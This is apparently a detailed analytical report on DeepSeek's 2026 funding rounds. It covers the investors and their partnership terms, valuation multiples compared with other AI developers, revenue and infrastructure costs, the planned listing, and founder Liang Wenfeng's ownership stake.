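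The size of the second round had a large effect on the total. If DeepSeek had kept to its original plan and raised 50 billion yuan at the same share price, its post-money valuation would have been 550 billion yuan, a rise of 57% since June instead of 73%. Each existing share would have been worth the same. The additional 55.5 billion yuan gave DeepSeek more cash in exchange for new shares, but it is not evidence that anyone thought more highly of the business.

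Percentage changes in the dollar valuation also include a small currency effect. The yuan strengthened from about 6.76 per dollar in the summer to between 6.68 and 6.70 in the autumn, which by itself adds about 1% to a valuation in dollars.

The size of the rise depends much more on the starting date. 中华网 starts in April, when DeepSeek was rumored in the market to be worth about $10 billion, and finds a sevenfold rise to $71 billion by July. Nobody is known to have bought shares at the April valuation, so the first round is the earliest point from which to measure a rise in the share price.

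## Who invested and what they received

Nearly all the money in DeepSeek's second round came from 31 new partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, a holding partnership that Liang controls and that owns 17.265% of the company. Their investment gave them stakes in the partnership rather than in DeepSeek directly, so they share in the company's value but have no vote.

### From Tencent to DeepSeek

Tencent reportedly invested 10 billion yuan. Its subsidiary Shanghai Hengxiu became a partner in Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership that bought new capital in DeepSeek's operating company. DeepSeek's registry entry therefore lists the partnership, not Tencent, as a shareholder.

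Tencent's subsidiary and the other investors are limited partners, so they can lose no more than they put in but have no say in running the partnership. Liang's company Hangzhou Chengce, the general partner, makes the decisions and casts the votes. Before the investors joined, the partnership had registered contributions of 6,000 yuan, of which Chengce held 83.33% and Liang the rest. Liang has since left the list of direct partners and Chengce's share has shrunk to 0.0001%, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). He still controls the partnership through Chengce, because the general partner's authority does not depend on how much it contributed.

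Tencent's subsidiary made 9.5653% of the contributions to the partnership, which holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, so Tencent's economic stake from this round is about 1.65%. If DeepSeek paid a dividend of 1 billion yuan, the partnership would receive about 173 million yuan, of which Tencent's share would be about 16.5 million, before taxes and costs. Chengce would cast all of the partnership's votes at a DeepSeek shareholder vote.

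Tencent had also put 10 billion yuan into the first round, in which outside investors bought in through another partnership with the same general partner, Hangzhou Chengli. STAR Market Daily reported in July that Chengli owned about 8.52% of DeepSeek and that Tencent held just over 33% of Chengli, which works out to about 2.8% of DeepSeek. The second round diluted this to about 2.3%. Tencent's two investments therefore give it roughly 4% of DeepSeek, worth about 24 billion yuan at the latest price.

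The July figures also help to settle how much DeepSeek was worth after the first round. Monolith's fund held 9.7% of Chengli, which held 8.52% of DeepSeek after the company issued the new capital. That gave the fund an indirect stake of 0.826%, which matches the 0.8265% in Anhui Korrun's stock-exchange filing. So the 351 billion yuan implied by the filing must be a post-money valuation. The rival figure of 400 billion may count the money raised twice.

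### The 31 partners

The five largest investors supplied 41.6% of the partnership's money.

| Investor | Share of the partnership | Economic stake in DeepSeek | Payment (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 9.5653% | 1.65% | 10.0 |
| CATL, through three funds | 9.5653% | 1.65% | 10.0 |
| China Mobile | 7.6522% | 1.32% | 8.0 |
| CITIC Securities | 7.6522% | 1.32% | 8.0 |
| Monolith | 7.1740% | 1.24% | 7.5 |

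*Second round only. The payments are calculated from Tencent's reported 10 billion yuan.*

The calculated payments for CATL and Monolith match the sums The Information's sources gave three weeks before the registry change, as relayed in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Those sources gave a combined figure for CATL and its chairman, Robin Zeng. DeepSeek has also reportedly hired one of its investors, the state-backed investment bank CITIC Securities, to prepare its planned stock market listing. The bank would be advising on a share sale while owning a stake that gains from a high price.

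Five internet companies hold 17.2% of the partnership: Tencent, the delivery company Meituan, the games company NetEase, the travel agency Trip.com and the social network Xiaohongshu. The telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom together hold 10.5%. The phone maker vivo, the appliance maker Midea, the electronics manufacturer Luxshare and the carmaker Geely together hold 9.5%. The chip designer GigaDevice, a fund connected with it, and a fund linked to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, together hold 6.4%. A fund associated with the insurer China Life holds 4.8%, and two vehicles of the investment bank CICC hold 1.9%. Investment firms such as Monolith, Boyu and IDG Capital hold about a third.

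The online retailer JD.com invested 3 billion yuan in the first round but is not among the partners in the second. The Information also named the memory-chip maker ChangXin and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, as investors. Neither is on the published list, so they may have invested through one of the funds.

Many of the partners are funds with their own investors. STAR Market Daily traced the money in Monolith's fund to 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili, the bubble-tea chain Mixue and Zijin Mining. Mixue's shareholders therefore have a tiny interest in DeepSeek, through Mixue, Monolith's fund and Hangzhou Chengyan. More than 20 listed companies also had indirect interests in the first round, according to *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026), a July report by the newspaper Securities Times (证券时报). Korrun's interest was 0.0114% of DeepSeek. Several of China's largest banks had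 a share through a national fund for green development.

### State, venture and technology money

钛媒体 divides the second round into 27% from state investors, 26.5% from venture capital and 41.9% from technology companies. These add up to only 95.4%, probably because some are shares of the second round and others are shares of both rounds combined. 智东西, citing the same report by The Information, also gives 27% as the state share of the second round, but says the technology companies' share of about 42% covers both rounds. Of the 156.5 billion yuan raised across the two rounds, state investors supplied about 19% and Liang supplied 12.8%, the 20 billion yuan he put into the first round. Subtracting these and the technology companies' 41.9% leaves just over 26% for venture capital, so the published 26.5% almost certainly covers both rounds too.

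The registry percentages give an approximate split for the second round alone.

| Source of money | Both rounds | Second round alone |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and industrial companies | 41.9% | about 41% |
| Venture capital and private equity | 26.5% | about 32% |
| State investors | about 19% | about 27% |
| Liang | about 13% | none |

The second column depends on how one classifies a few investors. The state share reaches 27% only if it includes the SMIC-linked fund along with the telephone companies, the state-backed financial firms and the national AI fund. In the first round the state share was 2%, all from the AI fund. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gives the state institutions and the technology companies equal prominence in its headline.

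### The capital outside the partnership

The national AI fund probably bought the small part of the new registered capital that did not go to Hangzhou Chengyan. 智东西 reports that Hangzhou Chengyan holds 3,438,974 yuan, which leaves 32,237 yuan. Calculating from the partners' contributions leaves 32,232 yuan, but those contributions include about 5,000 yuan from the general partner, which apparently bought no DeepSeek capital.

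The fund almost certainly received the remaining capital, which would have cost roughly 980 million yuan. The Information's sources said it invested the same amount as in June, which they rounded to 1 billion. 红星资本局's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) also lists it among the round's state investors, although it is not one of the 31 partners. None of the reports cites a registry entry confirming the fund's new holding. If it did receive the capital, its stake would have risen from 0.28% in July to about 0.39%.

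### Votes, information and the lock-up

*DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) gives the fullest account of the first-round terms, based on what people familiar with the deal told The Information. In return for giving up their votes and accepting the five-year lock-up, most outside investors got priority access to financial information and the right to invest first in later rounds, both common in venture deals. Liang's team also insisted on checking who was behind each fund, so that shares would not end up with unknown owners.

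The national AI fund, which invested directly, kept its voting rights in June and did not accept a lock-up. Some accounts suggest that those rights are limited. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), a commentary based on press reports, says they cover matters of computing power, though it also says Liang has 100% of the votes. With 0.28% of the shares, the fund could not have outvoted him, and nobody has reported that it had a veto. The same commentary says the other outside investors got no board seats.

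| | First-round partners | National AI fund in June | Second-round partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they invested | Through Hangzhou Chengli | Directly | Through Hangzhou Chengyan |
| Votes | None | Yes | None |
| Lock-up | Five years, or until a listing | None | Not reported |
| Information | Priority access to financial information | Not reported | Relatively little |

郭 reports that investors in the second round also had no votes, and that requests for better terms mostly failed. They reportedly received little information, which does not necessarily contradict the first-round promise of priority access, because an investor can see few documents before paying and still receive regular accounts afterwards.

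The partnership agreement for the second round is not public, and it is unclear whether investors accepted a lock-up. 钛媒体 reports that the round continued the earlier arrangement, but the only feature it describes is that investors joined as limited partners. The October account of The Information's report mentions the five-year lock-up only for the first round. A similar restriction seems likely, because the two partnerships have the same general partner and DeepSeek had no need to offer the newcomers better terms. First-round investors would also have had good reason to object if people who arrived five months later could sell before them. The available reports do not establish how long any second-round lock-up would last.

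The first-round lock-up could last much less than five years, because it ends early if DeepSeek lists on a stock exchange. Investors might still have to wait after a listing, as pre-listing investors in the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Zhipu did. Both companies' share prices fell sharply in 2026, partly because those restrictions ended, and DeepSeek could face similar selling once its investors can sell. 虎嗅网 warns that if DeepSeek does not list within the five years, investors could exit at the same time as employees cash in their options and leave.

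### What the terms do to the price

The investors' interests carry no votes and may be impossible to sell for years, so the price they paid should understate what ordinary shares would sell for. If investors would have paid 25% more for shares without these restrictions, for example, DeepSeek would be worth about 757 billion yuan at that price, not 605.5 billion. The 25% is only an illustration, as no source reports a discount.

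The lock-up probably matters more than the lack of voting rights. Liang owns about two-thirds of DeepSeek, so Tencent could not outvote him with its 4% even as an ordinary shareholder. Being unable to sell is a disadvantage, particularly in an industry where valuations can change sharply in a few months. Investors also depend on Liang's company to exercise the partnership's rights on their behalf, including in any dispute with DeepSeek, which he also runs.

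In the first round, the national AI fund and Monolith's fund paid nearly the same price per share, although the AI fund could vote and sell its shares and Monolith's could not. The comparison is a rough test of how much those restrictions lowered the price. The AI fund paid about 980 million yuan for about 0.28% of DeepSeek, which implies a valuation between 344 and 356 billion yuan, allowing for rounding. The price Monolith's fund paid implies 351 billion yuan.

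The freedom to sell may still have value. DeepSeek set the price and had more willing buyers than it wanted, so it could impose a lock-up without offering a discount. It may also have given the state fund better terms because it valued the government's support. The price investors paid therefore doesn't show how much an unrestricted share would have been worth to them.

In American venture capital, the terms usually have the opposite effect, making the valuation overstate what a company is worth. New investors often buy preferred shares, which come with protections that the founders' and employees' common shares lack. Suppose investors pay $50 million for 20% of a company, which makes the post-money valuation $250 million, and have the right to get their money back first. If the company is later sold for only $100 million, they take $50 million instead of the $20 million that a 20% stake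 would otherwise bring. That right made their shares worth more than the founder's from the start, but the valuation is calculated as if all shares were worth the same.

The finance professors Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They read the share terms in legal filings for 135 American start-ups with reported valuations above $1 billion, and used a model to value each class of share separately. The reported valuations were on average 48% higher than the model's estimates, and in 14 cases more than double. By the model's estimates, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion. The most generous protections included a guaranteed return if the company went public, a right to block a listing at a low price, and a right to be paid before all other investors.

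DeepSeek's known terms don't resemble these. None of the reports mentions a guaranteed return or a right to be repaid first, and the new investors have fewer rights than Liang. It would therefore be a mistake to cut DeepSeek's valuation to correct for a 48% overstatement. The unpublished partnership agreements could contain protections, such as a promise to buy investors out if DeepSeek fails to list by a certain date. But investors who could not negotiate over voting or selling probably won few other concessions.

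The study's more general point, that a single price misleads when shares carry different rights, does apply to DeepSeek. Given the known terms, the company's valuation is probably lower than it would have been if it had sold ordinary shares to the same investors. Some of those investors might still have paid too much for reasons of their own.

### Why investors accepted

STAR Market Daily reports that some of the internet companies in the round plan to do business with DeepSeek. Yicai describes what each industry could contribute. Internet companies could use DeepSeek's models in their social networks, content and online shopping. The telephone companies sell cloud services and have many corporate customers, and phone and appliance makers control the devices people might use for AI. The chip investors are close to the supply of the computing hardware DeepSeek needs.

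Part of vivo's 3 billion yuan may be payment for a good relationship with DeepSeek. If early access to DeepSeek's engineers helps vivo sell more phones, the investment could pay off even if the stake loses value. An investor like this will also mind a lock-up less, since it plans to keep its shares anyway. The price it accepts is therefore weaker evidence of what DeepSeek is worth to someone who gets only the shares. However, no report describes a contract that guarantees any investor such benefits.

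Supporting Chinese AI may have mattered as much to the state-backed investors as the return. Some other investors had no obvious connection to AI. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek融资中最低调的一笔钱，16.5亿元，来自一桌浙江实业家* describes a group of industrialists from Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, who pooled 1.65 billion yuan. It presents their investment as a way into AI.

Liang may also have wanted the terms to deter some investors. People close to him told The Information that he used the five-year lock-up to find investors who were not hoping for a quick profit. Start-ups don't usually impose one, and shares in ByteDance and OpenAI change hands privately. The investors who remained were therefore unusually willing to accept the lock-up, and a wider group of buyers might have demanded a discount.

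The best evidence that the terms were tolerable is that some first-round investors returned. Monolith put in about 3 billion yuan in June and 7.5 billion in the autumn, when the share price was 42% higher. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan in each round, which bought 2.8% of DeepSeek the first time and about 1.65% the second. Both had spent several months as partners in a vehicle run by Liang, and had been promised financial information that newcomers lacked. But they also stood to gain from a successful second round, because it raised the paper value of the stakes they already held.

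## What could justify the price

Investors valued DeepSeek at about 90 times its annual revenue, even when that revenue is estimated from its sales rate in September 2026, just after a large price increase. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, listed in November at about 23 times its revenue. For DeepSeek's valuation of 605.5 billion yuan to prove reasonable, its sales must grow several times over, or its future models must be worth far more than its current sales suggest.

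### Revenue and costs in 2026

The best figures for DeepSeek's revenue come from people who described its finances to reporters. It took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. In September, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* put its annualized revenue at $1 billion (about 6.7 billion yuan). Annualized revenue is the rate over a recent period, often a month, extended to a full year. DeepSeek was earning about $83 million a month by then and had not yet earned $1 billion in any year. Liang, who was raising money at the time, gave the figure at an investor meeting held under strict confidentiality rules, as 张 reports in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*.

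An earlier annualized revenue figure is hard to reconcile with the seven-month total. 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) cites a mid-July report that put annualized revenue at $400 million to $500 million, or 224 to 280 million yuan a month. Two months at that rate would bring in 448 to 560 million yuan, about as much as DeepSeek reportedly earned in all seven months. Either sales were tiny until early summer and then jumped, or the annualized figure was based on a few unusually good weeks. A jump is plausible because the V4 models came out only in April.

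DeepSeek earns nearly all its revenue from its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its models. Customers pay by the amount of text. On August 17 DeepSeek raised its prices. The price of a million tokens (fragments of text) of output from V4-Pro, its flagship model, rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*.

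The price increase could account for the entire rise in annualized revenue. Multiplying July's annualized revenue by 2.3, the smaller of the reported increases, gives $920 million to $1.15 billion with no growth in use. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had not lost any customers because of the increase, but customers can stay and buy less. But *DeepSeek被曝冲刺5000亿元估值！年化营收达67亿* (江, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's new small model, V4.1-Flash, went on sale on September 10 at about 60% less than the model it replaced. If many customers switched to it, use must have grown more than this calculation suggests.

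The chatbot is free and carries no advertising, so its users bring in no revenue, but they probably add to DeepSeek's costs. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, was 82.9% on the API but only 44.6% overall. If all 475 million yuan of revenue came from the API, serving API customers cost about 81 million, while total direct costs were about 263 million. Running the free chatbot may explain much of the difference of roughly 180 million.

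| Yuan | 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 48 million | 475 million |
| Net loss | 935 million | 715 million |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 1.2 billion | 11 billion |

*The 2025 revenue is a tenth of the 2026 figure.*

The infrastructure spending covers rented servers as well as chips and other equipment that DeepSeek bought. It can be 15 times the net loss because a company records the price of equipment as a cost gradually, over the years it expects to use it. Adding the loss to the revenue gives total recorded costs of about 1.2 billion yuan, unless DeepSeek had large income from other sources. So nearly 10 billion of the 11 billion yuan spent on infrastructure had probably not yet been recorded as a cost by the end of July. Spread over five years, that amount would add about 2 billion a year to costs, so the smaller loss in 2026 is weak evidence that DeepSeek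 is getting closer to making a profit.

### How the price compares with other developers

Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed on November 19. OpenAI is still private and has cut its valuation target to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*. In August, Bloomberg reported revenue of more than $65 billion a year for Anthropic, and CNBC reported $40 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's figure looks sound, since Yicai later reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, equivalent to $67 billion a year.

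| Company | Value | Annualized revenue | Value ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, second round | $91 billion | $1 billion (September) | about 90 |
| Anthropic, offer price | $1.5 trillion | $65 billion (August) | 23 |
| Anthropic, November 30 | $1.92 trillion | $65 billion (August) | 30 |
| OpenAI, target | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion (August) | 31 |
| MiniMax, June | $17.7 billion | $800 million (August) | 22 |

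MiniMax's ratio may well have been lower in late 2026, because its share price had fallen sharply. Zhipu, the other Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, announced annualized revenue of $1.8 billion, nearly twice DeepSeek's. At DeepSeek's ratio, Zhipu would be worth over $160 billion. Moonshot AI's June valuation of $30 billion would match that ratio if its annualized revenue were only about $330 million.

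If DeepSeek were valued at 20 times yearly sales, a little below Anthropic's ratio at its listing, it would need sales of about 30 billion yuan a year to be worth 605.5 billion yuan. Those sales would be four and a half times its September rate.

These ratios are only roughly comparable, particularly for fast-growing companies. Dividing MiniMax's June value by its annualized February revenue of $150 million gives 118 instead of 22. DeepSeek's ratio is about 200 using the July rate, and over 700 if sales from the first seven months are scaled up to a year. A buyer who expects rapid growth cares more about next year's sales than last month's.

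The values also differ in kind, since Anthropic's is a market price, OpenAI's is a target and DeepSeek's comes from a private funding round. DeepSeek's value includes an unusual amount of cash. Subtracting the 105.5 billion yuan it had just raised leaves 500 billion yuan for the business, or about 74 times revenue. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion from its listing and a private share sale, but that is 8% of its value, so subtracting it lowers the ratio from 23 to about 21. These adjustments narrow the gap between the two companies' ratios, but it remains very large.

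### What the models could earn

DeepSeek's reputation for strong models at low cost is the main commercial argument for the price. Analysts cited by Global Times consider its models and open research the best in China and an important reason it could raise so much. On October 17 DeepSeek released an update to V4.1-Flash that it says beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its overall margin of 44.6% is close to the 39% The Information gave for OpenAI in the first quarter and well below the forecast 63% it gave for Anthropic in 2026. DeepSeek's API margin was higher than both companies' overall margins because it needs fewer chips for the same work, but that comparison is less fair.

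DeepSeek also has room to charge more. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for its Kimi K3 model, and Anthropic charges $25 for Claude Opus 5. If DeepSeek raised all its prices by the ratio of Kimi K3's price to V4-Pro's peak price, and customers kept buying the same amount, its revenue would rise 3.8 times. That would take it most of the way to 30 billion yuan.

But many customers chose DeepSeek because it was cheap, and anyone can download its open models and run them without paying the company. Cloud providers can also sell access to the same models, which limits how much more DeepSeek can charge than the cost of running them. The 82.9% margin suggests that this limit was not yet strict in the first half of 2026, perhaps because DeepSeek runs its models more efficiently than others can. That efficiency would protect DeepSeek less after the August price increase, because a competitor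 with higher running costs could undercut it and still make money.

DeepSeek was also not trying hard to sell. Liang told investors in September that raising revenue was not a priority, and the company used more than 70% of its computing power to train new models and the rest to serve customers. An optimist can conclude that DeepSeek could sell more but has chosen not to yet. But this choice also hurts customers now. A Yicai headline of November 7 reports another outage, after which the company gave an average success rate of 91%. A business that depends on the API would probably want a more reliable supplier.

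Some investors disregarded sales when pricing DeepSeek because they think a model developer's value depends mostly on what its future models can do and on its chance of achieving AGI, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026). The argument is coherent, since a company that might build something enormously valuable is worth a lot even if it will probably fail. But nobody can measure that chance, and doubling the estimate doubles the price an investor can defend.

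### What the money can buy

DeepSeek reportedly plans to spend the new money on training models, computing infrastructure and staff. It opened about 150 positions in September, mostly for senior engineers, but computing will surely take much more than salaries. The data center at Ulanqab is the largest project reported so far. More computing power would let the company train larger models and serve more customers at the same time, which could increase revenue.

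American export controls reduce how much computing power DeepSeek can buy with the money it raised. 钛媒体 reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from 15 million to about 19 million yuan in China, more than five times its price in most countries. That increase reduces the number of servers the round can buy by about a fifth. If DeepSeek spent the entire 105.5 billion yuan on these servers, it would get about 5,550 of them, with 44,000 chips. At a fifth of the price, it would get more than 220,000 chips.

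Chinese chips are the obvious alternative. Liang told investors that using more of them for training was an important task, and The Information reported that Huawei might begin delivering training chips to DeepSeek in the fourth quarter. Supply from other Chinese firms is also growing. Moore Threads, which makes graphics processors, made a profit in the third quarter on revenue of 1.55 billion yuan, nearly 19 times the figure a year earlier. Running models for customers is easier than training them. In internal tests, DeepSeek found that its smaller models run well on gaming graphics cards and can handle most everyday tasks. Moving that work to cheaper cards would free its best chips for training.

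None of this guarantees enough chips for the largest models. 钛媒体 argues that DeepSeek's next problem is likely to be a shortage of computing power rather than money. If so, part of the second round could go unspent for some time. That cash would still be worth its face value, but holding it would not justify a price of 90 times revenue.

If the company can buy the equipment, it will need much higher sales to pay for it. Spending the whole round on equipment that lasts five years would add about 21 billion yuan a year in costs, over three times September's annualized revenue. Even if annual sales reached the 30 billion yuan needed for a price-to-sales ratio of 20, only 9 billion would be left for electricity, staff and everything else.

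### Partners and the state

Large companies among the investors have a reason to want DeepSeek to succeed, and they could become large customers. But raising annual sales from 6.7 to 30 billion yuan would take about 23 billion more, or about 800 million from each of the roughly 29 investors, and many of them are financial firms with little use for a language model. Investors would help more if they brought DeepSeek to their own customers, as the telephone companies and phone makers could.

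Purchases by investors are also weaker evidence of demand than purchases by customers with no stake in the company. Critics cited by 钛媒体 doubt that DeepSeek has a clear way to make money and suspect that some AI investment returns to the investor as revenue. For example, a technology company could invest 3 billion yuan in DeepSeek, which would then spend it on that company's cloud services or equipment. The investor would report higher sales and DeepSeek a higher valuation, although no outside customer had paid for anything. Nobody has reported such a deal in this round, but the investors include both potential suppliers and potential customers.

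Having state investors makes DeepSeek less likely to run out of money, because a government that wants a strong domestic AI company could help it obtain Chinese chips or find public customers. State investment is weaker evidence that shareholders will earn a good return, because a state investor can achieve its aims with cheap, openly available models that earn little.

### What a return of 20% a year requires

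An investor who wants to earn 20% a year for five years needs the stake to grow to about 2.49 times its purchase price (1.2⁵). DeepSeek would have to be worth about 1.5 trillion yuan ($225 billion) by late 2031, assuming it pays no dividends and issues no more shares. The sales it would need by then depend on the ratio of value to sales that buyers accept.

| Value ÷ yearly sales in 2031 | Sales needed | Growth needed each year |
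|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 billion yuan | 50% |
| 20 | 75 billion yuan | 62% |
| 10 | 151 billion yuan | 86% |

*Growth is from the September 2026 rate of 6.7 billion yuan.*

Sustaining 62% growth for five years is much harder than achieving it once, even for a company whose annualized revenue had just doubled in a few months. The growth would have to come from more use as well as higher prices. Ratios also tend to fall as growth slows, so the last row may be a better guide than the first.

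Dilution would raise the valuation DeepSeek needs to give today's shareholders the same return. If the company sells another 17.43% of itself to new investors, as it did in the second round, today's shareholders' stakes will shrink to 82.57% of their current size, and the company will have to be worth 1.82 trillion yuan. Fees also raise the required valuation, which is about 1.73 trillion yuan even without dilution for an investor whose fund manager keeps a fifth of the profit. Calculations like these may be why some interested investors decided to wait.

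The AGI argument leads to a different calculation. If DeepSeek has a 12% chance of being worth as much in 2031 as Anthropic was on November 30 ($1.92 trillion, or about 12.9 trillion yuan), and will otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value in 2031 is about 1.5 trillion yuan. That is enough for an average return of 20% a year before dilution. An investor who puts the chance at 6% should pay only half as much. The available evidence does not settle which estimate is right, so reasonable investors could disagree about the price by a factor of two or more.

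### The planned listing

DeepSeek is preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. In early September, 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, which was already examining its business and finances. DeepSeek and CITIC had not yet signed an agreement for tutoring, the supervised preparation that comes before a formal listing application in China. A person familiar with the matter later confirmed CITIC's role to National Business Daily, according to 郭.

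In September, the company also hired its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao (严文韬), a former partner at the venture capital arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. Yicai, citing market sources, reports that the company plans to submit a prospectus by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. Reuters' sources had said the timetable and size of the offering were still unclear. Liang had earlier said that he was in no hurry to list and that listing was not the goal.

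Buyers could use the prospectus to test the price before trading begins. Its audited accounts would show how much of the $1 billion rate DeepSeek collected and how quickly its equipment costs are growing. It should also describe the existing investors' terms and any large sales to companies that own part of DeepSeek.

A listing would then show what people pay for shares they can buy freely and resell the next day. If the market values the existing shares at less than 605.5 billion yuan, second-round investors will have lost money on paper. First-round investors, who paid less per share, would still have a gain at any value above about 425 billion yuan.

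Even a public price can be unsettled at first. Anthropic's value moved between about $1.3 trillion and $2 trillion in less than two weeks after its shares were listed. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The following week, amid a wider fall in technology shares, they dropped as low as $73.85. By November 30 they had recovered to $106.45, their highest close so far (AiSeek, 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*).

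Investors agreed on DeepSeek's price before Anthropic listed, so it does not reflect any of this. Anthropic's shares fell from $97 to $73.85, and a fall of the same percentage would cut DeepSeek's value by about 145 billion yuan, more than it raised in the second round.

A newly listed company usually sells only a small part of its shares, and most existing owners cannot sell theirs at first, so strong demand can push the price up. Anthropic's offering, for example, was about 6% of the company. For DeepSeek, the share price after early investors can sell would be a better test of its valuation than the first-day price.

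## How Liang came to own two-thirds of DeepSeek

Liang's economic stake in DeepSeek fell from about 89.5% in the spring of 2026 to 67.42% after the second round because DeepSeek issued new shares to other investors. The registry figures show no sign that he sold any of his own. His stake still gained value because investors paid more per share in the second round than in the first.

### Direct and indirect holdings

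Liang holds part of DeepSeek in his own name and a larger part through a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en. His economic stake is his direct holding plus his share of Cheng'en's holding.

中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists five shareholders after the registry change of November 17.

| Shareholder | Share of DeepSeek | Part that belongs to Liang |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.70% | about 41.8% |
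| Liang, directly | 25.60% | 25.6% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (second-round investors) | 17.27% | almost none |
| Hangzhou Chengli (first-round investors) | 7.04% | almost none |
| National AI fund | 0.39% | none |

*The last column is calculated from his reported total of 67.42%.*

To reach that total, Liang must own about 84.1% of Cheng'en. The rest of the partnership, equivalent to 7.9% of DeepSeek, belongs to others.

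### From 84% to almost 90%

In February 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Propels Founder Toward Ranks of World's Richest* put Liang's stake at 84%. DeepSeek had no outside investors at the time, and experts gave Bloomberg valuations ranging from $1 billion to more than $150 billion.

Almost all of the 84% was indirect. Until April 2026 DeepSeek had a registered capital of 10 million yuan, and Liang held 100,000 yuan of it, or 1%, in his own name. That month the company raised its registered capital to 15 million yuan and Liang took all of the new capital, which increased his direct holding to 5.1 million yuan, or 34%. The Standard's *DeepSeek increases registered capital by over 50pc* and Digitimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* both give these figures.

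Liang's total stake in DeepSeek rose by only about 5 percentage points, from 84.3% to 89.5%, when his direct stake rose from 1% to 34%. Most of the increase in his direct stake came out of his own indirect holding, because Cheng'en's share of DeepSeek fell from 99% to 66% and he already owned 84.1% of Cheng'en. The rest came at the expense of Cheng'en's other owners.

Caproasia's *China $20 Billion AI Startup DeepSeek Co-Founder Liang Wenfeng Increased Share Capital* (2026) reports that the April change raised his total ownership to 84.3%. That is almost certainly his stake before the change, since it equals 1% plus 84.1% of Cheng'en's 99%.

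| Date | Total registered capital (yuan) | Liang's part, direct and indirect (yuan) | His stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | 10,000,000 | about 8.43 million | 84.3% |
| After the April increase | 15,000,000 | about 13.43 million | 89.5% |
| After the first round | 16,447,496 | about 13.43 million | 81.65% |
| After the second round | 19,918,707 | about 13.43 million | 67.42% |

*The first two percentages assume that his share of Cheng'en has not changed. DoNews' *梁文锋任职16家企业* (2026) dates the increases in registered capital to April, July and November.*

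Digitimes explains the April increase as a way for Liang to secure a veto. Under Chinese company law, major decisions such as mergers and charter changes need two-thirds of the votes, so a shareholder with more than a third can block them. But the first round diluted Liang's direct holding to 31%, too little for a veto on its own. The lasting effect of the April increase was a larger economic stake. Without the increase, and with outsiders buying the same percentages, he would now own about 63.5% of DeepSeek.

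### Why some reports said 78%

In mid-July several reports put Liang's stake at about 78%, which The Straits Times attributed to an estimate by the Bloomberg Billionaires Index. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng overtakes Amodei and Brockman as AI’s richest founder*, the index revalued his holding on July 13, using a company valuation of $50 billion. The registry entry for the first round came to light only on July 15, according to a STAR Market Daily report that day.

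Bloomberg probably started from Liang's old stake of 84.3% and adjusted it for press reports about the round. Selling $7.4 billion of new shares at a valuation of $50 billion would leave Liang with 84.3% × (1 − 7.4/50), or 71.8%. His own reported $3 billion would buy another 6%, bringing the total to 77.8%.

If that was the method, it contained two errors that partly canceled out. It left out the April increase, which made the result too low, and it counted shares for Liang's $3 billion that the registry does not show. The 81.65% figure is better because it is based on the registry entry.

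### The missing shares for his 20 billion yuan

Liang was the largest backer of the first round. One of Jiang's sources said Liang put in about 20 billion yuan "out of his own pocket", and Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), a Chinese technology publication, gives the same amount. Yet his 13.43 million yuan of registered capital did not change.

The first round added 1,447,496 yuan of registered capital, all of which went to Hangzhou Chengli and the national AI fund. The fund paid about 980 million yuan for roughly 45,900 yuan of it, or about 21,300 yuan for each yuan of registered capital. At that price, all the new capital cost about 31 billion yuan. The round was reported to be 51 billion yuan, and the difference of 20 billion is the amount Liang is said to have invested.

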